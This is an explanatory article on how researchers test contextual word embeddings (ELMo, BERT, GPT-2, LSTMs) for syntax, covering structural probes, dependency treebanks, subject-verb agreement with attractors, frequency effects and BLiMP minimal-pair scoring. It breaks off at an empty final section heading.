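# Parse trees and grammatical agreement in contextual word embeddings

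## Word vectors, parse trees and two ways to test for grammar

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in text. It turns each word of a sentence into a contextual word embedding, which is a vector (a list of several hundred numbers or more) computed from the word and its surroundings. Contextual embeddings from ELMo and BERT, two models from 2018, set new records on a range of language-processing tasks, although neither model was given a grammar or parsed sentences. Researchers found that such models usually assign a higher probability to a verb that agrees with its subject than to one that doesn't, and that a linear map recovers much of a sentence's parse tree from the word vectors. It is less clear how much we can conclude from either finding.

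### Fixed and contextual vectors

Methods older than ELMo, such as word2vec and GloVe, assign one fixed vector to each vocabulary entry, so "play" gets the same vector in a theatre review and in a baseball report. Hewitt (2019), in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, describes a fixed embedding as a function that takes a single word w and returns a vector h, and a contextual embedding as one that takes a whole text (w₁, …, w_N) and returns a vector for every position, (h₁, …, h_N).

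*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ELMo, shows the effect on the word "play". Its nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors include "playing", "game", "players" and "football", a mix of nouns and verbs, many related to sport. With ELMo's vectors, "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder is closest to "play" in a sentence praising someone's all-round play, and "play" in a sentence about a Broadway contract is closest to "play" in one about actors with good parts in a successful play. Parsing needs vectors that change with context because "chef" may be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next, and a fixed vector can hold general facts about the word but not its role in a particular sentence.

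ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) gets its vectors from LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time and carry a state forward. Peters and colleagues trained two LSTMs on about 30 million sentences: one reads left to right and predicts the next word, and the other reads right to left and predicts the previous word. Each LSTM has two layers, stacked on a context-free vector that the network builds from the word's spelling. Each word gets three vectors, one from spelling alone and two that depend on context. Each contextual vector joins the outputs of the two LSTMs end to end, so half of it depends on the word and everything before it, and the other half on the word and everything after it.

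BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a transformer, a network that updates the vectors of all the words at once, layer after layer, instead of processing each direction separately. Each word's new vector draws on a weighted mixture of all the others. Such a network cannot learn by ordinary next-word prediction, because the next word is already in its input. So Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of these with a blank marker, and trained the network to restore the originals. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with no grammatical labels. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 layers and 1,024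 numbers per vector. Because BERT splits some words into pieces, Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the vectors of the pieces to get one vector per word.

Both models are small and dated by 2026 standards, but most methods for finding syntax in vectors were developed on them. BERT's vector for a subject can contain information about a verb that comes later. Today's chat models descend from the left-to-right design, in which a word's vector can reflect only the words up to that point, so this difference matters when comparing their results with BERT's.

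### Heads, links and distances

The sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one out of food. Hewitt uses a version of this example to explain why syntax might help a model that only predicts words. If the sentence opens a story, the chef might find no food at the store and go on to the next one, or might stock up and return to the restaurant. The second continuation is much more likely, but a model that attached "was out of food" to the nearest noun would tend to predict the first.

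A dependency tree makes the right attachment explicit. In *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021), every phrase has a head, informally its main word, and the rest of the phrase depends on it. Each word therefore depends on one other word, except the root, at the top of the tree. In Hewitt's tree for the example, the root is "was". "Chef" depends on "was", "ran" on "chef", "to" on "ran" and "store" on "to".

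Tree distance is the number of links on the path between two words:

- was – chef: 1 link
- was – chef – ran – to – store: 4 links

Linear distance, which counts word positions, gives the opposite ranking. "Store" is right next to "was", and "chef" is six positions away. The example is useful because a method that relies on nearness in the string picks a different noun from one that relies on nearness in the tree.

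The tree distances between all pairs of words in a sentence also determine every link in the tree, though not which word in each link is the head. Joining all the pairs at distance 1 recovers the links. Hewitt and Manning built their test for parse trees on this fact.

### Where the trees come from

Researchers take their trees from treebanks, which are collections of parsed sentences. The best known for English is the Penn Treebank of 1993, whose *Wall Street Journal* portion supplied the sentences for Hewitt and Manning's experiments. The Penn Treebank records constituency (phrases nested inside larger phrases), so researchers who want dependency links must convert it with rules that choose a head for each phrase. More than one set of these rules is in use, as the lecture slides *UD for English* point out. Hewitt and Manning used the Stanford Dependencies scheme.

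The main resource for other languages is Universal Dependencies (UD), an open project that annotates many languages by one set of guidelines. It began with ten treebanks. Its *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release. The next release, Universal Dependencies (2026), contains about 2.3 million sentences.

A tree in a treebank is an analysis that linguists chose, and they could have chosen differently. The example sentence is a case in point. UD's guideline on the verb "be", Universal Dependencies' *cop* page, makes the predicate the head and "be" its dependent, partly because languages such as Russian and Hebrew often leave the verb out. In "Sue is in shape" the root is "shape". By the same rule the root of the chef sentence is "food", with "chef" and "was" both hanging from it, and "chef" is then two links from "was" instead of one. ("Store"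 stays at four, since UD also hangs "to" from "store" and so removes a link lower down.)

Names are another such case. UD attaches every later word in a name to the first word, while an alternative in *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (2025) attaches each word to the one before it. So the first and last words of a four-word name are one link apart under UD and three under the alternative.

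Some choices have no clearly right answer. In Swedish, UD treats "kunde" ("could") as an auxiliary, so the head of "she could sing" is "sing". It treats "gillade" ("liked") as a full verb, which is itself the head. "Började" ("began") has some properties of both, and de Marneffe and colleagues concede that annotators must make "a somewhat arbitrary choice", which changes the head of the entire sentence. They describe UD as a compromise among competing aims, including fidelity to each language, speed of annotation and ease of computer parsing.

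The trees are still useful as a standard. Both analyses of the chef sentence place "chef" nearer to "was" than "store" is, which is what matters for meaning. But if a model's vectors fit one convention better than another, a low score against a treebank that uses the other is weak evidence that the model lacks syntax. Hewitt and Manning give this as one reason to measure distances rather than heads, since the vectors can depart from the annotators' choice of head in a disputed construction and still encode roughly the same tree shape.

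### Behavioural tests and probes

A behavioural test is one way to look for grammar in a model, using only the model's predictions. The researcher writes sentences in which matching the verb to the wrong noun would give the wrong verb form, then checks which form the model makes more probable. The original chef sentence does not work for this because "chef" and "store" are both singular, so both take "was". If the sentence begins "The chef who ran to the stores", the correct verb is still "was", but matching it to "stores" would give "were". A left-to-right model gives probabilities for "was" and "were" as the next word. For BERT, the researcher writes out the rest of the sentence and puts the blank marker where the verb should be.

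Hewitt calls such studies observational and says their advantage is that they need no hypothesis about how the model gets its answer. But a correct answer doesn't show how the model got it. The model might find the subject using something like a parse tree, or it might use a cruder rule that happens to work on the test sentences, such as making the verb agree with the first noun.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a linguistic property from another model's internal vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a procedure in which the researcher runs sentences through the language model, saves the vectors from some layer, pairs them with labels from an annotated corpus, and trains a classifier on the pairs. The language model is frozen, meaning that it does not change during this training. The researcher then scores the probe on new sentences.

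In an early example, Peters and colleagues' ELMo paper trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech from its vector. The classifier was right 97.3% of the time with ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.8% with the second, while specialised taggers of the day reached 97.3% to 97.8%. The second layer was better for distinguishing the senses of ambiguous words, scoring 69.0 against the first layer's 67.4. Because the information in the vectors depends on the layer, probing studies usually report results for each one.

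The result also depends on the probe. The probe is trained on labelled examples, so a good score may partly reflect what it learned from them. Hewitt acknowledges that we would like to know whether the model learned some phenomenon, but a probe tests only whether the model encodes it "in a manner extractable by my probe". A more flexible probe might succeed where a linear one fails, but then it becomes hard to tell how much of the success is due to the probe rather than the model.

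### Four claims

Belinkov notes that researchers have taken good probing scores as evidence of the "quality" of the vectors, the "readability" of the information or its "extractability", often without defining the terms, and that some have gone further and read off how the model does its job. Much of the disagreement about syntax in language models comes from moving between claims of different strength in this way. There are four to keep apart, and the chef sentence can illustrate each of them:

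1. **The model behaves as if it followed a rule.** After "The chef who ran to the stores" it makes "was" more probable than "were", and it does the same across many sentences of this type.
2. **A probe can decode the structure.** From the vectors alone, the probe recovers that "chef" is close to "was" in the tree and "stores" is far away.
3. **The model uses the structure.** If a researcher alters the vectors so that "stores" takes the subject's place in the decoded tree, the model's preference moves from "was" to "were".
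4. **The model knows the grammar.** It has something general enough to deserve the name, which covers unfamiliar words and rare constructions as well as common ones. People who accept all the same experimental results can still disagree here, because they disagree about what knowing a grammar requires.

Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the next. A model could pass every agreement test while storing its syntax in a form that a linear probe misses. Early probing work tended not to test whether a language model uses the information that a probe can decode. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe and the language model separately, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the language model's own predictions depend on that information. A probe might recover parse trees from BERT's vectors even if BERT makes little use of them when predicting missing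 words.

There was some reason early on to take that possibility seriously. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, surveyed over 150 studies of BERT and found plenty of evidence for syntax in its vectors. But they also described an experiment by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT's predictions did not change when the input had shuffled word order or lacked its subjects and objects. They reasoned that either BERT's syntactic knowledge is incomplete or BERT does not need to rely on it for its tasks. They thought the second more likely, because other researchers had given BERT extra training in parsing and found that it made little difference to performance on later tasks.

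## Subject-verb agreement as a test of sentence structure

A present-tense English verb takes one form with a singular subject and another with a plural one, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". The head noun of the subject determines the form, and other words can separate it from the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is "the keys to the cabinet" and its head is "keys", so the verb would be "are" whether "cabinet" were singular or plural.

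*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used this fact to test whether neural networks learn sentence structure. Any number of words can come between subject and verb, as in "The building on the far right that looks old and shabby is a bank", adapted from one of the paper's examples. A model that uses only the last few words will therefore sometimes miss the subject. But distance alone is a weak test, because the rule "agree with the latest noun" also gives the correct verb here. The rule fails when there is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number is opposite to the subject's. "Cabinet" is an attractor in the sentence about keys, and "The ratio of men to women and children is unclear" has three.

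A dependency tree shows which noun the verb agrees with, since it links "keys" directly to "are" and places "cabinet" lower down, inside the phrase that modifies "keys". Linguists therefore treat agreement as evidence that people represent a sentence as a hierarchy of phrases and not only as a string of words. Changing one short word can change which noun the verb agrees with, even when the nouns and their order stay the same. The next verb should be plural after "The toys of the boy", because its subject is "toys", but singular after "The toys that the boy", because its subject is "boy".

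Still, choosing the verb form requires only finding the subject's head and its number, so a model could pass the test without computing anything like a full parse. Linzen and colleagues wrote that success would be "highly suggestive" of an ability to master hierarchical structure, which is a fair description of the strength of this evidence.

### The first large test

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs and cut each one off just before the verb. The verb in the original text gives the right answer, so nobody has to parse the sentences. They trained a small LSTM on 9% of the sentences and kept 90% for testing. The training was supervised, with the network trained directly to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural.

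The network was wrong on only 0.83% of the test items, but most sentences are easy. The subject often stands right next to the verb, or the nouns in between have the same number as the subject. Even networks trained on only the nouns of each sentence, in order, were right about 95% of the time.

On the harder items, where the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the LSTM's error rate was 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. A nouns-only network got 46.4% of these items wrong, and the latest-noun rule would get all of them wrong. With four attractors, the LSTM's error rate rose to 17.6% and the nouns-only network's to 84%. So the LSTM was getting useful information from the other words, such as prepositions and verbs.

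The network depended heavily on words like "that", which can mark the start of a relative clause (a clause that modifies a noun, such as "that this article lists"). Its error rate was 3.2% with one attractor and no relative clause. The rate rose to 9.9% with a relative clause that began with a word like "that", and to 25% when the sentence left that word out, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". People find the clause boundary in such sentences without the "that", which the network often failed to do.

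Linzen and colleagues then trained the same kind of network as a language model, to predict the next word, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two verb forms. Its overall error rate was 6.78%, about eight times that of the supervised network, and on the items with the most attractors it did worse than chance. To check whether a 50-unit network was too small to predict words and track agreement at once, they tested a Google language model with about a billion parameters, then the state of the art, on 500 sentences for each number of attractors. The Google model made errors on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor, against 32.6% for their small language model on the same sentences. With four attractors, the Google model did worse than always answering "singular". They concluded that word prediction alone isn't enough to learn agreement, and that a network needs more direct training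 on grammar.

### Sentences without meaning

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues overturned this conclusion about two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTM language models on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and tested the English model on the 2016 sentences. It did far better than the Google model and came close to the supervised network. The Google model was larger and had seen more text, so size cannot explain the improvement. Gulordava and colleagues credited careful tuning of the network and its training settings, though they did not work out which differences mattered. The 2016 failure was specific to those networks and did not show a limit on what networks can learn from word prediction.

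Gulordava and colleagues also saw that a model could sometimes pass the original test without using syntax. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", for example, it can choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such clues, they used nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. They took treebank sentences with at least three words between the two agreeing words and replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. They left function words like "the" and "for" in place. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the model should still give "finds" a higher probability than "find".

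The English LSTM chose correctly in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonce ones. A version that could use only five words at a time scored 58.2% on the nonce sentences, and always picking the more frequent form scored 42.5%. Scores on nonce sentences were higher in the other three languages, at 80.8% in Hebrew, 85.5% in Italian and 88.8% in Russian. The English scores are based on only 41 suitable original sentences from the treebank, all from two constructions.

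Gulordava and colleagues also tested native speakers on the Italian items. The speakers chose the right form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonce sentences, only about three points above the LSTM in each case. People and the model shared some errors. In one item, which means roughly "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", "pedestrian" should agree with "orchard", but both people and the model tended to attach it to "rules". That reading is reasonable when there is no meaning to guide the choice, so an error on a nonce sentence isn't always a failure to follow the grammar.

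### Results by construction

Real text contains few examples of the rarer constructions, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. Each pair has a grammatical and an ungrammatical version of one sentence, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical version the higher probability. Marvin and Linzen trained their LSTM on the same text and with the same main settings as the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. They also asked people online to make the same choices. Minimal pairs like these became the basis of larger tests like BLiMP.

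*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested BERT on all three sets of sentences, with the blank marker in place of the verb. Goldberg expected BERT to do badly, because its only built-in information about word order is a label for each position. But on the Wikipedia sentences, both sizes of BERT were right 96% to 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. On the English nonce sentences, the smaller BERT scored 83% and the larger 80%. The table gives Marvin and Linzen's scores for their LSTM and for people, along with Goldberg's scores for the smaller BERT. The tested verb is in bold.

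| Position of the verb | Example | LSTM | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | The author **laughs** | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| In a clause after another verb | The bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 99% | 83% | 93% |
| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| After a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater **smile** | 56% | 84% | 88% |
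| After an object relative clause | The author that the ministers like **laughs** | 50% | 89% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The author that the ministers **like** laughs | 84% | 95% | 78% |

The LSTM results in the table are less encouraging than those on the nonce sentences. Whenever a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb, the LSTM did barely better than chance. It scored 50% on object relative clauses, but its errors followed a pattern. In the basic version of these sentences, it was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, and only 18% of the time when the subject was plural and the noun in the clause was singular. It tended to choose singular verbs and verbs that agreed with the nearer noun. Marvin and Linzen thought their sentences were probably harder than those that Gulordava and colleagues had found in treebanks.

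Small changes to the test sentences can also affect accuracy. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) tested the best English model from Gulordava and colleagues on Marvin and Linzen's sentences after capitalising the first letter of each, which had been in lower case. Accuracy on verbs after a prepositional phrase rose from 65% to 84%. Hao suspected that capitalised "The", which occurs almost only at the start of a sentence, helped the model identify the subject.

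BERT's scores look much better than the LSTM's, but Goldberg warned that they are not strictly comparable:

- **BERT's input includes the words after the verb.** These can give the answer away. Goldberg dropped the "is" and "are" items from the Wikipedia and nonce sets for this reason, because the noun after "is" or "are" often has the same number as the subject.
- **Some verbs were left out.** BERT can fill a blank only with a word that is a single entry in its vocabulary, so Goldberg discarded items where either verb form was missing. This removed 23,368 of 152,300 template pairs, including all those with "swims", which had been an especially hard verb for Marvin and Linzen's LSTM (60% correct even in simple sentences). Missing words tend to be rarer ones, so the discards probably helped BERT.
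- **BERT had far more training text**, over thirty times as much as the LSTM.

A left-to-right model helps settle how much the first difference matters. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) ran Marvin and Linzen's templates on the largest GPT-2, a 2019 transformer that predicts each word only from the words before it. It scored 96% after a prepositional phrase, 97% after a subject relative clause and 99% after an object relative clause. A model can therefore do very well on these templates without seeing the words after the verb. By then the 2016 conclusion was clearly wrong, since networks trained only to predict words usually choose the verb that agrees with the subject, even past several attractors.

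### Does a correct verb mean the model found the subject?

Hao tried to answer this more directly by dividing the model's preference for one verb form among the words of the input. If the LSTM matches verbs with subjects, the subject should get the largest share. The model did better at agreement on constructions where this happened more often (a correlation of 0.65), and Hao concluded that LSTMs do match verbs with their subjects. But the evidence is mixed. The subject had the largest share in only 65% of the simplest sentences and in 16% of those with an object relative clause that began with "that". The word "the" often had as large a share as the nouns, even though it is the same in singular and plural. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, instead looked inside an LSTM and found that it relied largely on two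 units to track number over long distances.

Researchers can also approach the question by changing the words in the test sentences. A rule about subjects and verbs should work for any subject and verb. Marvin and Linzen's templates used only a few verbs, so a model could score well on those and fail on others.

Newman and colleagues use a made-up example to explain the problem. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model makes "are" more probable than "is", but "exists" more probable than "exist". The model would get a perfect score on a test that uses only the verb "be". They proposed two scores to replace the usual one. Let c be the words around the verb, and let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the correct and incorrect forms of a verb ℓ from a long list.

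- The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c). It measures whether the model can conjugate any verb.
- The model-weighted score is Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)], summed over all the verbs. It measures how often the model would produce a correct form if it wrote the verb itself.

In the toy case the first score is 0.5. If the two correct forms together have a probability of 0.7 and the two incorrect forms 0.3, the second score is 0.7.

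With about a thousand verbs per model, the equally weighted scores were almost always lower than the usual ones. In sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", the score for one version of BERT fell from 0.89 to 0.67. GPT-2's score fell from 0.96 to 0.76 after a prepositional phrase. Scores fell most, by up to 40%, for verbs to which the model gave low probability in that context. The model-weighted score for BERT in the same "bankers" sentences was 0.92. So text written by these models will mostly have correct agreement, but the models don't apply the rule to every verb. Whether that counts as success depends on whether we want to know how a model will behave or how general its grammar is.

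### How word frequency affects agreement

One reason for the drop might be that models learn agreement separately for each pair of words, such as "dogs" and "bark". Wei, Garrette and colleagues tested this in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021). They trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia, so they knew each copy's exact training data. On nonce sentences, the error rate was 15.6% for subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in a training sentence and 17.6% for pairs that never had. On natural sentences, the rates were 3.3% and 8.8%. A model that had only memorised pairs would perform at chance on the unseen ones, with a 50% error rate. The much lower rates are good evidence that BERT has categories broader than individual words.

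However, BERT's accuracy depended heavily on how often each verb form appeared in the training text. For example, "combat" occurs 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. BERT's error rate on nonce sentences was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as frequent.

To confirm that frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back a controlled number of them, and retrained BERT from scratch. BERT made steadily fewer errors as the number of training examples of each verb form rose from 1 to 10,000. In a second series, they fixed the number of examples of one form and varied the number of examples of the other. BERT wrongly chose the competing form more often as its frequency increased.

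Wei and colleagues then used probes to find out why BERT made these errors. For rare verbs, the probe often could not recover from the vector whether the verb form was singular or plural. Here BERT may have the right rule but lack the information about which form is which. It seems to need between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn this. But when one form was much more common than the other, the probe could still recover the number from the vector, and BERT predicted the common form anyway. Wei and colleagues left open whether BERT has the rule in these cases but overrides it, or has no rule at all. They described BERT as a learner of rules with "noisy observations", but acknowledged that this description doesn't fully cover the second kind of error.

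Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, reached a more pessimistic view by combining nonce sentences with Marvin and Linzen's constructions. For each construction, they generated 10,000 meaningless sentences, such as "The gift in the origins reflects", in which any noun between subject and verb was an attractor. BERT did well on most constructions without an attractor but performed close to chance on those with one.

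This seems to contradict Goldberg's score of 80% to 83% on nonce sentences. But that score mostly measured easy cases, since 311 of the 383 nonce pairs had no attractor and only nine had two. The easy cases don't fully explain the difference, because Goldberg's two models still scored 81% and 75%, well above chance, on the 63 pairs with one attractor. Lasri and colleagues' sentences are also short and bare, and may contain fewer clues to where a clause begins and ends.

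Lasri and colleagues also replaced one word at a time in real sentences. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject made little difference. Replacing words close to the verb hurt BERT's performance more, even when those words belonged to a different clause and should have been irrelevant. They took this as a sign that BERT relies partly on familiar word sequences. The near-chance scores are strong evidence that BERT doesn't follow a rule that ignores which words are in the sentence. They are weaker evidence that it has no grammar at all, and Lasri and colleagues point out that some linguists think human grammar is also partly tied to particular words.

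### People make agreement errors too

People make agreement errors too, so we shouldn't expect models to make none. Speakers sometimes say things like "The key to the cabinets were rusty", and readers often fail to notice the mistake. They read "were" faster in that sentence than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", which is equally wrong. Psychologists call this agreement attraction. The usual explanation is that readers search memory for a plural subject when they reach "were", and "cabinets" is a partial match.

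*Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022) compared people with BERT on nonsense sentences and found that attractors lowered the accuracy of both. BERT's accuracy generally fell further, while people had more trouble than BERT with complex sentences that had no attractor. So BERT's failures on nonce sentences are only partly human-like.

Marvin and Linzen's results already gave some reason to doubt that models and people make the same errors, which could suggest that they use similar methods. In "The author that the ministers like laughs", where the verb under test is "like", people were right 78% of the time and the LSTM 84%. The distracting noun, "author", is far from the verb but is the subject of the main clause. Marvin and Linzen suggested that a noun's grammatical role confuses people, while its nearness to the verb confuses LSTMs.

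von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested this much more thoroughly with eleven left-to-right transformers of up to 4 billion parameters. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives a word in its context, and compared it with how long people took to read the same verbs. In people, attraction appears reliably only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical. A good model of human reading should show the effect there and nowhere else.

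For prepositional phrases, as in "The slogan on the posters were designed", the models closely matched the reading data. The wrong verb had an average surprisal of 11.3 bits and the right one 5.5, which makes the wrong verb more than fifty times less probable. When the subject was singular, a plural noun before the wrong verb lowered the verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits, making it about five times more probable. All eleven models showed this effect. Nine also showed an effect with plural subjects that does not appear in the reading data.

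In object relative clauses, such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", the distracting noun ("marines") comes before the subject ("officer"). People showed the same pattern as before with these clauses, but no model reproduced it, and the models disagreed with one another. Some predicted effects in the opposite direction to any the theory allows. Von der Malsburg and Padó concluded that current transformers do not explain how people process agreement. They also suggested that models may show attraction only because the training text contains people's attraction errors. English may not be typical, since Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, found that model measures matched human results in English, German and Turkish but only partly in Russian.

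People make agreement errors too, so models shouldn't be expected to score perfectly, but a similar error rate isn't evidence that models and people use a similar method. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tracked attraction errors during training and suggests that models may rely on narrower patterns or surface rules instead of one general agreement rule.

### Rare words and invented nouns

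Word frequency still affects accuracy in newer tests. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, sorted agreement pairs by how common their content words were. The largest GPT-2 scored 96% on pairs with frequent words and 71% on pairs with rare ones. A small GPT-2 they trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech scored 91% and 60%. Both models use an old design, so the gap may be a different size in the much larger models of 2026.

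As a remedy, they also let each model search a store of its training sentences, and mixed the words that followed the most similar stored contexts into its predictions. This raised the largest GPT-2's score on rare words from 71% to 83% and left its score on frequent words about the same. Retrieved sentences helped most when they had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence, and helped little when they were similar only in meaning. Part of the difficulty with rare words therefore seems to be retrieving patterns that are in the training text.

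A model that depends on familiar words might still be learning an agreement rule from them. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) argues that word pairings help learners find the rule. A learner who often meets "dogs" with "bark" can link the two even when other nouns intervene, and so discover that verbs agree with their subjects and not with nearby nouns. Networks trained on artificial text learned to generalise when subjects and verbs predicted each other to a suitable degree, and speech to children appears to have the right statistics. If this is correct, we should expect frequency effects in a system that learned the rule this way, and they don't show that the rule is missing.

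The best test of that idea is a word the model has never seen. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, added two invented nouns, one singular and one plural, to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which accept pictures as well as text. The nouns started as random vectors, and the models had no access to their spelling, so a final "s" could not identify the plural. Training changed only these two vectors. In one condition the nouns appeared in sentences that revealed their number, such as "The wug shook its tail". In the other, the captions were identical for both nouns, and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several.

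Studdiford and Misra then tested agreement on 2,800 new sentence pairs with up to three attractors. Both models performed above chance regardless of the number of attractors, even when they had learned the nouns from pictures alone. They did worse than with real nouns, and their performance fell as the number of attractors increased. The new vectors had also moved towards those of real nouns with the same grammatical number.

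Memorised pairings cannot explain the picture result, because no text had linked the new nouns to a singular or plural verb. The models must represent number in a general way that extends to new nouns. But the test used only familiar verbs, so it doesn't show whether the models would handle new verbs equally well, and Wei and colleagues found that BERT's weaknesses were with verbs.

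## Minimal pairs, BLiMP and the difference between probable and grammatical

Agreement is only one rule of English grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which uses minimal pairs like Marvin and Linzen's to test a much wider range of English constructions. It has become a standard test. The method relies on the assumption that a sentence's probability is evidence of whether it is grammatical, which some linguists deny.

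### How to score a pair

Multiplying together the probabilities that a left-to-right model gives to each word in turn yields the string probability P(s), the probability of the whole sentence. Researchers use its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(s) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The model gets a pair right if log P(good sentence) > log P(bad sentence), however small the margin. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Random guessing would give 50%.

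Because the method scores the whole sentence, words after the verb can affect the result. Warstadt and colleagues give the pair "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". A model might fail to expect "are" after "the cats" and still get the pair right, because "are numerous" is much more probable than "is numerous". They compared this method with methods that score only the critical word, and the results were similar overall. But Transformer-XL, an early transformer, did much worse on agreement when the whole sentence was scored.

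BERT has no string probability of this kind, since it predicts each word from the words on both sides. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) tested as a way of scoring sentences. The researcher hides one token at a time, records the log probability that BERT gives to the original token, and adds up the results:

PLL(s) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens)

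*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) illustrates the comparison with made-up numbers. If BERT gives "These patients do respect themselves" an average score of −0.8 and "These patients do respect himself" −6.0, it gets the pair right.

The sum is not the log of a true probability. In "Hong Kong", each word makes the other almost certain, so the two together barely lower the score, however rare the name is. The same happens when BERT splits a rare word into pieces, because the visible pieces help BERT predict the hidden one. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that the original method inflates the scores of such words, and introduced a version that also hides the later pieces of the same word. This changes BLiMP results, so BERT's scores in different papers may not be comparable.

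### What BLiMP contains

BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 categories. Each set, or paradigm, tests a single contrast, and syntax textbooks discuss nearly all of the phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each paradigm, and a program filled it in from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Some of the sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

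BLiMP checked its labels on five pairs from each paradigm, asking 20 people per pair to choose the more acceptable sentence. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs. Individuals agreed 88.6% of the time, which is the usual human baseline.

The table shows scores on six of the categories for two older kinds of model (a 5-gram model and an LSTM), GPT-2 and people. The 5-gram model predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, and the LSTM is the one Gulordava and colleagues trained.

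| Category | Good / bad version | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted **themselves** / **herself** | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles **disgust** / **disgusts** Kayla | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't **disturbing** / **boasting** Mark | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
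| Negative polarity items | The truck has **clearly** / **ever** tipped over | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew **fewer than** / **at most** six guys | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 categories | | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any" that need something like "not" or "only" in the sentence. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. In the example, "which" can move to the front only if "bikes" moves with it.

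GPT-2 was close to people on agreement and well behind them on islands and quantifiers, though it was the only model that did much better than chance on islands. But its agreement accuracy fell by 22 points when there was an attractor. This is much worse than the near-perfect scores that Newman and colleagues got from a larger GPT-2 on Marvin and Linzen's templates. One possible reason is that those templates used fewer than 200 words, and agreement accuracy depends on which words a test uses.

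Warstadt and colleagues thought that the amount of training text mattered most. The LSTM and Transformer-XL had different designs but scored about the same overall after training on roughly 100 million words each. GPT-2 trained on an estimated 8 billion. But on the hardest categories, the LSTM and Transformer-XL improved so slowly with more text that, at the same rate, they would have needed well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people.

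### Newer models and the hardest pairs

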